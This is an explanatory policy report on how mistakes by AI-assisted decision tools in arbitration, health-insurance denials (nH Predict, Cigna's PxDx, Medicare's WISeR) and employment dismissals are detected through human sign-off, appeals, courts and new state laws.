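The second step is the most promising. The roofer's lawyer would see that the email was missing and could have it added before anyone decided anything. An ordinary arbitrator who privately asks a chatbot for a summary gives the parties no such chance. The step also adds little work, because the people checking the summary already know the file and have a strong motive to find omissions that hurt them. It would work less well for someone without a lawyer who skims the summary.

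But the parties approve only the AI's interpretation of their submissions. If the AI then wrongly rejects an email as written approval, or gives too much weight to an invoice, they have to rely on the human arbitrator to notice. The physicians in the sign-off experiment missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. An arbitrator with a short file and more time might do much better, but the association has published no comparable test.

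The tool may also learn arbitrators' mistakes from its training data. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that developers had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, and that they would benchmark its drafts against expert human judgment. This should make it decide much as experienced arbitrators do. But courts don't review awards on the merits, so if construction arbitrators tend to misread a common clause, the tool may learn the same misreading and still score well on the benchmark.

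The association estimates that a small construction case without live witnesses would take 30 to 45 days with the tool instead of 60 to 75, according to Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. That seems plausible, as drafting is slow work and the association knows how long its cases take. It also promises lower costs. Its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, has spoken of a flood of requests to use the tool, which suggests demand for a faster and cheaper process.

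There is much less evidence about accuracy. AAA-ICDR states that starting with a narrow set of cases allowed it to test and validate the system's accuracy, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback throughout development. Neither announcement includes an error rate. The association could have several arbitrators decide the same closed cases without AI, then compare their results with the tool's and with one another's. It could also publish how often the human arbitrator changes the recommended outcome, though a low rate could mean either good drafts or careless review.

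### Guidelines and California's new law

Arbitration bodies have so far relied mostly on guidance. Mayer Brown lists guidelines from institutions in Stockholm, Vienna, China and the United States. Reynolds gives the typical advice that arbitrators should do their own reasoning, disclose AI that materially helped with drafting, and verify every citation and fact. Jeanniot would have avoided the annulment by verifying citations and facts in this way. French law is firmer and allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators.

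Early in 2026, California's legislature took up a stricter measure, SB 574, which would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded that California arbitrations could not use the AI arbitrator if the bill became law. Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reported that a state Senate analysis raised questions about the attempt to regulate arbitrators.

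By June, lawmakers had added two prohibitions to the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators would be barred from replacing their independent analysis with AI and from assuming that a source exists when an AI tool cannot cite it in a verifiable form. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that well-meant safeguards could impede the responsible use of new technology. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that lawmakers dropped both additions, as well as a clause that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award.

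The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), keeps two rules for arbitrators. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

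The first rule leaves the AI arbitrator's position in California uncertain, and a court may have to settle the question. The tool assesses the merits before the human arbitrator does, which looks like part of the decision-making process. The law makes no exception for parties who agree to use the tool. The association could reply that the human arbitrator decides everything and the AI only makes suggestions.

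The second rule is clearer and probably more useful. If it had applied in Quebec, Jeanniot would have had to tell the parties about the sources the AI tool had found, and Osman's lawyers could have looked them up before the award instead of after. The rule would not help the roofer, because the email was in the record and the AI added nothing from outside it.

Neither rule comes with a penalty for arbitrators. A losing party would still have to find out that the arbitrator had used AI and persuade a judge that breaking the rule justified vacating the award. Another part of the same law allows complaints that an arbitrator broke the ethical standards, but only against arbitrators and providers that have chosen to seek certification from California's State Bar. The proceedings are confidential, and the law does not let the State Bar change an award. The duty to hand over records covers only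 some mediations, so a losing party could not use it to obtain an arbitrator's prompts or drafts.

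## How are wrong insurance denials found?

A US patient whose insurer overlooks a nurse's note can usually ask for two reviews, one inside the insurer and one outside it, whereas the roofer whose arbitrator overlooked an email had nobody to reconsider the facts. But the material differs at each stage of a claim, so an error that is obvious at one stage may be invisible at the next.

| Stage | Material available | Usually out of sight |
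|---|---|---|
| Doctor's request | The patient and the full medical record | The insurer's tools and internal instructions |
| Algorithm | The data its designers chose to include | Anything else, such as the stairs at home |
| Clinician's sign-off | The recommendation, perhaps a summary, and the file if the clinician opens it | Patterns across other patients |
| Denial letter | The stated reasons, which the patient can compare with her own condition | The summary and the prediction |
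| Internal appeal | The file and anything the doctor adds | Denials that nobody appealed |
| External review | The insurer's case file, any new evidence and the coverage rules | How the tool reached its answer |

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes further appeals in Medicare Advantage. If the automatic independent review also upholds the denial, the patient can request an administrative hearing, then go to an appeals council and finally to a federal judge.

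An outside doctor who reaches page 88 of Mrs Hallam's file may well approve her two weeks. But that doctor decides only whether her stay meets the coverage rules. Nobody at this stage asks why the tool predicted four days, so the tool may make the same prediction for the next patient who lives alone on a third floor. The correction also comes late. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) by five to six days on average.

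### What the Senate found inside UnitedHealthcare

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles post-acute requests for several insurers. According to a company declaration in the *Lokken* lawsuit, naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals like Mrs Hallam's. The dispute is about skilled nursing facilities.

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, while its rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Medicare had relaxed some admission requirements during the pandemic, so stricter federal rules can't explain the increase.

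The company was automating its reviews over the same years. In early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. One of the model's inputs was how often the company already denied the service, so requests for frequently denied services were more likely to go to staff, who could deny them. According to the minutes of an internal committee, requests were handled faster and denials increased, and the extra denials came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review".

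That explanation could be correct. A tool that shows a reviewer an overlooked fact can turn a wrong approval into a right denial, much as the court assistant helped law students find defects in creditors' papers. But denials would also rise if the tool highlighted reasons to deny and missed reasons to approve. Somebody would have to reread the extra denials with the full files to tell which happened.

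In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials of post-acute care would be appealed and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use these predictions to recheck its weakest denials before sending them, or to find wrong denials that would probably cost it nothing because patients were unlikely to appeal.

CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests that CVS thought it should deny. These "Mistake" approvals, as CVS called them, were ten times as common for post-acute admissions as for acute hospital admissions. So an insurer can estimate how often a tool departs from the answer the insurer wants. The same method would also count wrong denials if independent doctors supplied the right answers.

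None of this isolates the effect of AI. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the data troubling whether predictive technology or human discretion lay behind the decisions. Some evidence also suggests that nH Predict isn't to blame for high denial rates in general. Across the insurers that the federal inspector general examined in June 2024, KFF reports denial rates of 54% for rehabilitation hospitals and 65% for long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use the tool, compared with 12% for skilled nursing facilities. Insurers evidently don't need nH Predict to deny a lot of expensive care, although it may still have raised denials where naviHealth did use it.

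### Where the 90% error rate comes from

In their 2023 complaint, the patients and families suing UnitedHealth in *Lokken* allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this figure on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or an administrative judge reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denials.

Suppose both figures are right and UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials. Patients would have appealed 200 of them and won 180. Even if all those rulings were correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody re-examined the other 99,800. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and no court has tested that figure yet. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of the tool's predictions, since a denial can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the predicted length of stay.

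UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls the idea a "faulty premise". The magistrate judge left that question for later in the case. The surviving part of the lawsuit is mainly a contract claim. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them instead. The outcome could therefore depend on whether doctors really decided or merely approved the tool's output, rather than on how accurate its predictions were.

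In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which records UnitedHealth had to hand over in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). The order covers documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It also covers the internal AI Review Board's records on the tool, the savings UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth, and documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who made post-acute recommendations. The staff records matter because care coordinators are a poor check on a prediction if their pay or job depends on agreeing with it, and the news outlet STAT had reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow the algorithm.

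The court was not persuaded that the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines mattered to a contract claim, so it did not order UnitedHealth to produce them. That ruling is reasonable if the question is who made the decisions. But without the tool or its inputs, the plaintiffs' experts can't test a stated reason by changing one fact and rerunning the prediction.

The judge also refused the plaintiffs' request for records from rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, because naviHealth does not use nH Predict there. But records from places without the tool would give researchers a useful comparison. If denials had risen just as steeply there, something other than the tool was probably driving the increase.

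By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about damages, though expert reports and the request to sue on behalf of all affected customers were still to come. The plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains that one of their measures is how much customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. A court could calculate that overpayment without finding out how many patients UnitedHealth wrongly refused.

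UnitedHealth published a review that found minor issues with how the company develops its medical policies, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). The review did not evaluate how staff apply those policies to patients.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the test or procedure on a bill with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can sign off on rejecting a whole batch of claims at once without opening any patient's file.

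According to internal Cigna documents reported by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. That average is calculated over batches, and many claims probably weren't looked at individually.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. These are fair corrections to accounts that describe PxDx as an AI refusing treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and Cigna didn't explain in its reply what the doctors' approval added.

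If Cigna's list and the diagnosis code are both right, the denial will normally be right even if no doctor reviews it. The doctor's review is meant to catch exceptions, such as a miscoded diagnosis or a patient with an unusual reason for the test, which are visible only in the file. In the terms used in the sign-off experiments, a reviewer who never opens the file has a detection rate of about zero for these errors.

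Appeals could not make up for this, because few people were likely to file them. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna used PxDx to reject his claim for a vitamin D test. Cigna upheld its decision on internal appeal, but an external reviewer then found that the test had been medically necessary.

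### Why have more New York appeals succeeded?

External review is the most independent check in the process, and New York has some of the best data on it. Researchers analysed about 51,000 appeals for a 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA. Reviewers overturned 38% of the appealed denials in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

Reversals by independent reviewers are better evidence of error than reversals by insurers, because an outside reviewer saves nothing by siding with the patient. Patients normally have to lose an internal appeal before they can request an outside review, so the insurer has usually had a chance to correct the denial. In 2025, independent reviewers still disagreed with about half of the final denials that patients contested.

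The number of appeals rose along with the success rate. Under Shavell's theory, more appeals should bring in weaker cases and lower the success rate. Because both rose, it is harder to explain the trend away as a few very determined patients appealing strong cases. Insurers may have been making worse denials, but doctors may also have become better at writing appeals, or the mix of disputed treatments may have changed. Overturn rates vary by treatment. Reviewers overturned more than 78% of home healthcare denials and a little over half of those for prescription drugs.

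The study did not examine causes, so it doesn't show that AI made denials worse. Overturn rates ranged from about 36% at MetroPlus Health Plan to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living, with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Anthem between about 40% and 50%, but these differences don't clearly point to AI. The researchers could not calculate a detection rate because they had no data on all denials in the state.

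### What the inspector general's figures add

The June 2026 report on skilled nursing facilities by the federal inspector general (HHS OIG) gives more direct evidence about the tools because it reports naviHealth's results separately. naviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, compared with 95% of all appealed skilled nursing denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's.

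A 99.7% overturn rate is hard to defend. It is close to the rate of the reviewer in Schwartz's objection to Shavell, who reverses every appeal without reading it. Either nearly every denial that patients contested was wrong, or UnitedHealth was approving almost anything that anyone appealed. In the second case, the outcome of an internal appeal depended mostly on whether the patient was able to file one.

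The report is much weaker evidence about AI, because the inspector general compared companies and contractors, not decisions made with and without AI. The denial rate at naviHealth was three percentage points higher than at insurers working without a contractor. nH Predict might explain the difference, but so might differences in how sick the patients were or the training naviHealth gives its staff.

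Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, against 11% for everyone else. Some of that gap may be justified, because nursing home residents can already get some care where they live. But a mistaken rule of thumb about these residents would produce the same gap, whether a tool or a human reviewer applied it. Each denial letter might look reasonable, so someone would have to compare many requests to see the pattern. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them. To isolate AI's effect, the data would also have to record which tool was used and what it recommended.

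### Medicare pays companies to screen requests

In January 2026 the US government introduced AI screening into traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers a set of services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies review requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explains the process in *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*:

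1. A doctor asks the company for approval, or provides the service anyway and faces a review before Medicare pays.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, with automatic approval wherever possible.
3. If the company wants to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and discuss the case with a reviewer.
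5. If the doctor provides the service and Medicare denies the claim, the doctor or patient can appeal.

The last step is a serious weakness. An appeal requires a denied claim, so someone must first give the injection without knowing whether Medicare will pay for it. If a patient gives up after the refusal, no one files a claim or an appeal.

The companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, which gives them an incentive to deny care. CMS has tried to offset this. A company loses its payment for a case if an appeal succeeds, bears the cost of resubmissions, and faces audits that can reduce its pay or end its contract. These are real safeguards, but the penalty for losing appeals may be small. In Medicare Advantage, appeals reverse about 9% of all denials. At that rate, a company would keep its payment for the other 91%, including any that were wrong. Resubmissions may catch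 many more errors, because they take the doctor less work than an appeal and don't require treatment first.

The audits could matter most because they can examine denials that nobody challenged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the programme and has released about 1,000 pages. According to EFF (2026), a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. EFF opposes the way WISeR works, but this figure comes from CMS's reporting guide.

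### What happened in the first months

Texas provides rare data on how often clinicians change an outcome. About 62% of requests there received initial approval, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed (22 of every 38).

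This is very different from a doctor rejecting claims in batches. The software may be working as intended if it approves only the clearest cases and passes everything else to a person, so 58% isn't necessarily its error rate. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were wrong, and it comes from one state in the programme's first months.

Other early records describe failures that would have kept errors from being found. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, quotes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS had learned that the company in Arizona had sent no decision letters. The company in Washington had issued blank or incomplete ones. A patient who receives a blank letter can't compare the reasons for a denial with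 her own condition. The Arizona company replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

EFF found that Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Some of those approvals were presumably wrong, but no patient had a reason to complain about them. Elsewhere, two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and the one in Washington State denied more than it approved.

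Delays can have the same effect as a denial. *WISeR Snapshot Report*, from Senator Cantwell's office, includes figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where urgent approvals took one day before the programme and 15 to 20 days under it. Nearly 100 patients there were waiting for steroid injections. The senator is a critic of WISeR, and the hospitals have an interest in faster payment, but CMS's letters independently confirm that some companies had backlogs.

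Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients received steroid injections 15% less often than expected and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the team could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

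Some of the drop may come from requests that doctors never submitted. Michael Barnett, another of the researchers, suggested that doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. A doctor who expects a refusal or weeks of paperwork may stop proposing the injection. If the patient needed it, no sign-off, appeal or audit of denials could find the error, because there is no denial. Researchers would have to follow the patients, for instance by comparing how many in each group later needed surgery or stronger painkillers. The study also measures the effect of the whole programme, and doctors might have cut back just as much if human reviewers had handled every request.

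WISeR is still running, but its future is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. That gave Congress a faster way to repeal it, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that leaves WISeR in place expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again to stop it in the next spending bill. If they fail, it should run until the end of 2031, and CMS may add more services and regions.

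### Can a law make the clinician decide?

Several states have tried to keep decisions about denying care with a person. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for physicians and other qualified health professionals. A tool that helps with the decision must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Arizona went further with a law that took effect in mid-2026. It requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

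These laws should prevent an insurer from sending out an algorithm's denials with no human involvement, but they are less likely to prevent careless sign-offs. Cigna's doctors approved the PxDx denials, and insurers told the Senate subcommittee that physicians made every final denial on medical grounds. SB 1120's rule about individual circumstances is more useful because a regulator can test whether an insurer followed it. If Mrs Hallam's insurer had ignored the nurse's note, a regulator could reasonably ask which of her circumstances it had considered.

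State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, or in the many employer health plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds. In *Lokken*, the court had already dismissed several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims on that ground. California's law would therefore do little for Medicare Advantage patients like those whose denials made nH Predict widely known.

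There is very little public evidence on compliance. SB 1120 lets state regulators inspect the tools, but inspecting the software would not show whether doctors read the files. Better evidence would come from computer logs that record which pages a reviewer opened, for how long, and how often the reviewer rejected the tool's recommendation. These records would need careful interpretation, because a doctor could learn to leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. But a thousand denials at 1.2 seconds each would strongly suggest that the doctor had not read the files.

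For now, regulators mostly ask insurers what AI they use. In a survey published in 2025 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state insurance regulators, 84% of 93 health insurers said they used AI or machine learning in some way. Such surveys help regulators decide where to look, but they don't measure how often mistakes occur.

### Car and home insurance

AI is common in other kinds of insurance too. In earlier surveys by the same association, 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers said they were using, planning to use, or exploring AI or machine learning. There is far less public evidence about wrong denials by these insurers, partly because their customers have no equivalent of the external medical reviews that produced New York's 51,000 cases.

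Some errors should be easier to notice. Suppose an insurer's software looks at photographs of a dented car and prices a new bumper. When the garage removes the bumper and finds a bent frame, it has physical evidence that the estimate was too low, and it wants to be paid for the extra work. The garage can find the error even if the car's owner doesn't know that software produced the estimate. Mrs Hallam had no one on her side who could see the tool's mistake as clearly, although her doctor came close.

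Unequal treatment is much harder for one customer to see. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in 2022 after a difficult claim for hail damage to her roof. She alleges that the company's fraud-detection algorithms subject Black customers to more scrutiny. Her lawsuit relies on a survey of about 800 homeowners, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. State Farm denies discriminating, and in 2023 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. The survey could reveal a difference that no single claim file would show, but it could not establish that an algorithm caused it. To show that, Huskey would need State Farm's records of which claims its software flagged and what its staff did next.

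## Who checks an employer's internal ruling?

A dismissed worker can usually appeal only to another manager at the same employer, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses treatment can often ask an independent doctor to reconsider. After that appeal, most workers' only option is a legal claim, and many Americans have no grounds for one. There is no known measurement of how often AI errors in internal HR rulings are caught at any stage.

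### From the investigation to the internal appeal

In a British misconduct case, a manager or HR officer normally investigates, a different manager holds a hearing, the employer sends a written outcome, and the worker can appeal. Workers' complaints, called grievances, follow a similar path. Churm (2026) notes in *Grievances Written By A Bot* that a tribunal can increase compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably fails to follow the Acas code.

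Suppose an HR investigator asks a language model to summarize six interviews about a warehouse worker accused of breaking a safety rule. One witness said a supervisor had ordered the worker to do it, but the summary leaves this out. One manager reads the summary and dismisses the worker. Another manager receives the same summary for the appeal.

If the two managers each had a 40% chance of catching the omission independently, at least one would catch it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). But if both read only the summary, the second reading adds almost nothing. Asking the same AI tool whether the dismissal was fair wouldn't help much either, unless someone gave it the full interviews.

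The appeal does let the worker add what they know. The Acas code says employers should normally provide copies of written evidence, which may include witness statements, before the hearing. A worker who has the fifth statement can point to it. The appeal manager then has to follow it up, which doesn't always happen.

In *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd* (2026), an employment tribunal judgment, the employer did not use AI but made a mistake that software could easily make. Lambert repaired rooflights for a company of about 65 people. A colleague compared his timesheets with vehicle trackers and CCTV and found just over ten hours that he had claimed but apparently not worked. Lambert said he had worked through his breaks and added the time to his day, and that his line manager allowed this. Rachel Owen, a director, dismissed him for gross misconduct without asking the line manager, who later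 told the tribunal that the practice had existed for as long as she had worked there.

Owen had both investigated and decided the case, and her letter didn't explain why she had rejected Lambert's account. The company's other co-founder heard the appeal and rejected it the same day. He relied on an earlier phone call with the operations director, which he did not disclose to Lambert. The tribunal found the dismissal unfair. A program that compared timesheets with tracker data would probably have flagged the same ten hours, and it would have had no record of what the line manager allowed.

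### What can a British tribunal correct?

Lambert won because his employer had acted unreasonably. The judge did not decide the misconduct case again. A tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the worker was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated reasonably. It also asks whether a reasonable employer could have chosen dismissal. The judge must not substitute a personal view of the right outcome, so an employer can win even if its decision was wrong.

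This test still gives the warehouse worker a better chance than the roofer had after an arbitrator overlooked an email. Rhodes and Hornsey argue in *Generative AI and dismissal* (2026) that an employer may struggle to show reasonable grounds if it relied on an AI summary that omitted context or misstated evidence. That seems right, particularly when the missing interview was already in the employer's file. A worker would find it much harder to challenge an error that a careful investigation could not have found.

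But a worker must first get a case to a hearing. Employees generally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, though this falls to six months in January 2027, when the cap on compensation also ends. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* reports that individual claims rose by 39% in 2025/26 while tribunals dealt with 12% fewer cases. The backlog reached 64,000 individual claims in March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Lambert lost his internal appeal in September 2025 and won at the tribunal in June 2026, with his compensation still undecided.

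Awards can also be modest. In *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, a Scottish tribunal awarded £10,926.46 for an unfair dismissal. Some workers will reasonably decide that a year of litigation isn't worth it, even if they are sure the employer was wrong.

### Have tribunals ruled on managers' use of AI?

The law firm Howard Kennedy says managers' use of AI has become an issue in its own cases and is coming up more often in tribunal litigation. But as far as the firm knew, no tribunal had formally considered whether relying on AI makes a manager's decision unfair. No published judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the question.

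It is also unclear how many managers use AI this way. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, describes managers pasting investigation notes and draft outcomes into AI tools, but gives no numbers. Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* reports the firm's own poll of 200 HR professionals, 60% of whom suspected AI involvement in at least one employee grievance. The poll gives no figure for managers' use of AI.

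Workers' use of AI may still encourage managers to use it. Churm describes 20-page AI-generated grievances that list many possible legal breaches and bury the main complaint. An HR officer with several of these to answer has good reason to ask AI for a summary, which might leave out the one incident the worker cared about.

In the nearest precedent, *Alom v Financial Conduct Authority*, HR staff wrote a script for the manager who ran a disciplinary hearing. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair if the decision maker relies on a script prepared by someone else?*, the script called one of Alom's answers "evasive", and the dismissal letter used the same word. The Employment Appeal Tribunal saw some force in the argument that the script's wording influenced the outcome, but concluded that it had not done so here. The manager had given evidence under cross-examination,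 and according to the judgment, published by The National Archives, the employment tribunal was entitled to accept that the decision was the manager's alone.

A judge could treat an AI-drafted script similarly. But a manager who reads a draft that suggests a decision can then sincerely believe they made that decision independently. Cross-examination may expose a manager who never read the file, but it is less likely to show whether a summary changed the mind of one who did.

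Documents from the time can reveal more. In *Miss E Kolaniak vs Nice Systems UK Ltd* (2026), a software company had made an information security manager redundant in December 2024 after consulting her. In two emails that October, before the consultation, an HR director had already treated her departure as settled and urgent. The judge called the emails "particularly telling" and found that the consultation was a sham. Managers had also ignored a grievance that Kolaniak had asked them to treat as her written response.

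Kolaniak had not seen the emails when she gave up on the internal process. The company handed them over during disclosure, the stage of a tribunal case when each side produces relevant documents. The emails showed that the process was unfair, but not that the outcome was clearly wrong. The judge thought the company would have dismissed her fairly within six months anyway, and awarded her £6,957.45.

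AI prompts could serve as evidence in the same way as those emails. A prompt such as "write a letter dismissing this worker", dated before the hearing, would be strong evidence that the manager had already decided. Rhodes and Hornsey expect the tribunals' broad definition of a document to cover prompts and AI output. Lewis Silkin, also a law firm, warns that overburdened tribunals may reject a broad request, such as asking whether the other side used ChatGPT, as a "fishing expedition". A worker is more likely to succeed with a narrow request tied to a specific problem.

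The worker could point to such a problem if the dismissal letter contained an invented quotation. A missing interview would help less, because a tired manager could have overlooked it too. The chat may also have been deleted. The law firm Howard Kennedy notes that many users delete old chats, some organisations delete them automatically, and tribunal claims often take more than 18 months to reach a hearing. The firm thinks missing records would hurt the employer's defence, so employers have a reason to keep them.

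In *Chand v EE Ltd*, described in HRreview's *Employment tribunal roundup*, a manager dismissed a long-serving employee after treating four incidents together as fraud. The tribunal rejected the fraud finding on all four but upheld the dismissal on the basis of one incident. The appeal tribunal overturned that ruling because fairness depends on the employer's actual reason at the time of dismissal. If a manager acts on an unreliable score and a language model writes a more respectable reason into the dismissal letter, the tribunal should therefore judge the score, but it can do so only if somebody reveals that the score existed.

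Rhodes and Hornsey advise managers to read the evidence and decide first, as Judge Rodriguez in Texas sometimes does, and use AI only to help draft the letter. Churm warns that workers are likely to recognise AI writing by its tone. The detection experiments give reason to doubt that, at least for people who rarely write with AI.

### How much further can other workers go?

| Outside route | Who can use it | What the outsider decides |
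|---|---|---|
| British employment tribunal | Mostly employees with enough service | Whether the employer acted reasonably |
| US court | Workers with a specific legal claim, such as discrimination | Whether the employer broke that law |
| Private arbitration required by an employer | US workers whose contracts require it | Usually the same legal claim, in private |
| Union grievance arbitration | Workers covered by a union agreement | Usually whether the employer had just cause |
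| European data protection law | People affected by solely automated decisions | Whether a person was really involved, and what the employer must disclose |

In the United States, an at-will worker usually has no legal remedy for an employer's honest mistake. The warehouse worker would probably have no claim if the only problem was the missing interview.

Many employers also require workers to take legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These arbitration agreements often prevent workers from bringing claims as a group. A lone worker in a confidential arbitration may never see enough decisions to find a pattern of discrimination like the one in the experiment with HR and banking staff. If the arbitrator gets the facts wrong, courts rarely intervene.

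Union grievance arbitration is probably the strongest of the five checks for an error of this kind, because the arbitrator reconsiders the facts instead of asking whether the employer's mistake was reasonable. Union contracts commonly require just cause for dismissal, and an independent arbitrator can hear witnesses, decide what happened and reinstate the worker. The fifth witness could tell the arbitrator what the supervisor said. But only a minority of US workers have such contracts, and the union normally chooses which cases to pursue. The arbitrator may also use AI to search or summarise the evidence, as some members of the National Academy of Arbitrators do.

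### How a court tested Uber's human reviewers

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer can avoid the rule by involving a person, so courts have to decide how much involvement is enough.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and said that staff on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found too little evidence that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and they had not spoken to the drivers in person.

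The court ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and a score for the likelihood of fraud. Both companies had objected that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything.

The appeal court was right to ask for evidence, since any company can say that a person reviewed a decision. Cigna's doctors, who rejected claims in batches, would probably have struggled to answer the same questions. But the right to a human decision gives little protection when that human relies on a bad summary. A manager who met the warehouse worker, considered the AI summary and made a real choice would probably pass the test, even though the summary left out the decisive interview.

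Later European law has extended the protection somewhat. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score relies heavily on it. That reasoning might cover a misconduct score that managers almost always follow. EU countries also had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules requiring a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Britain relaxed its version of the automated-decision rule in 2025 but kept safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

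### California will require corroboration

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a workplace AI bill in 2025, objecting that it required notices even for harmless tools, according to HR Dive. He signed a narrower one, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. California's union federation sponsored SB 947, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)).

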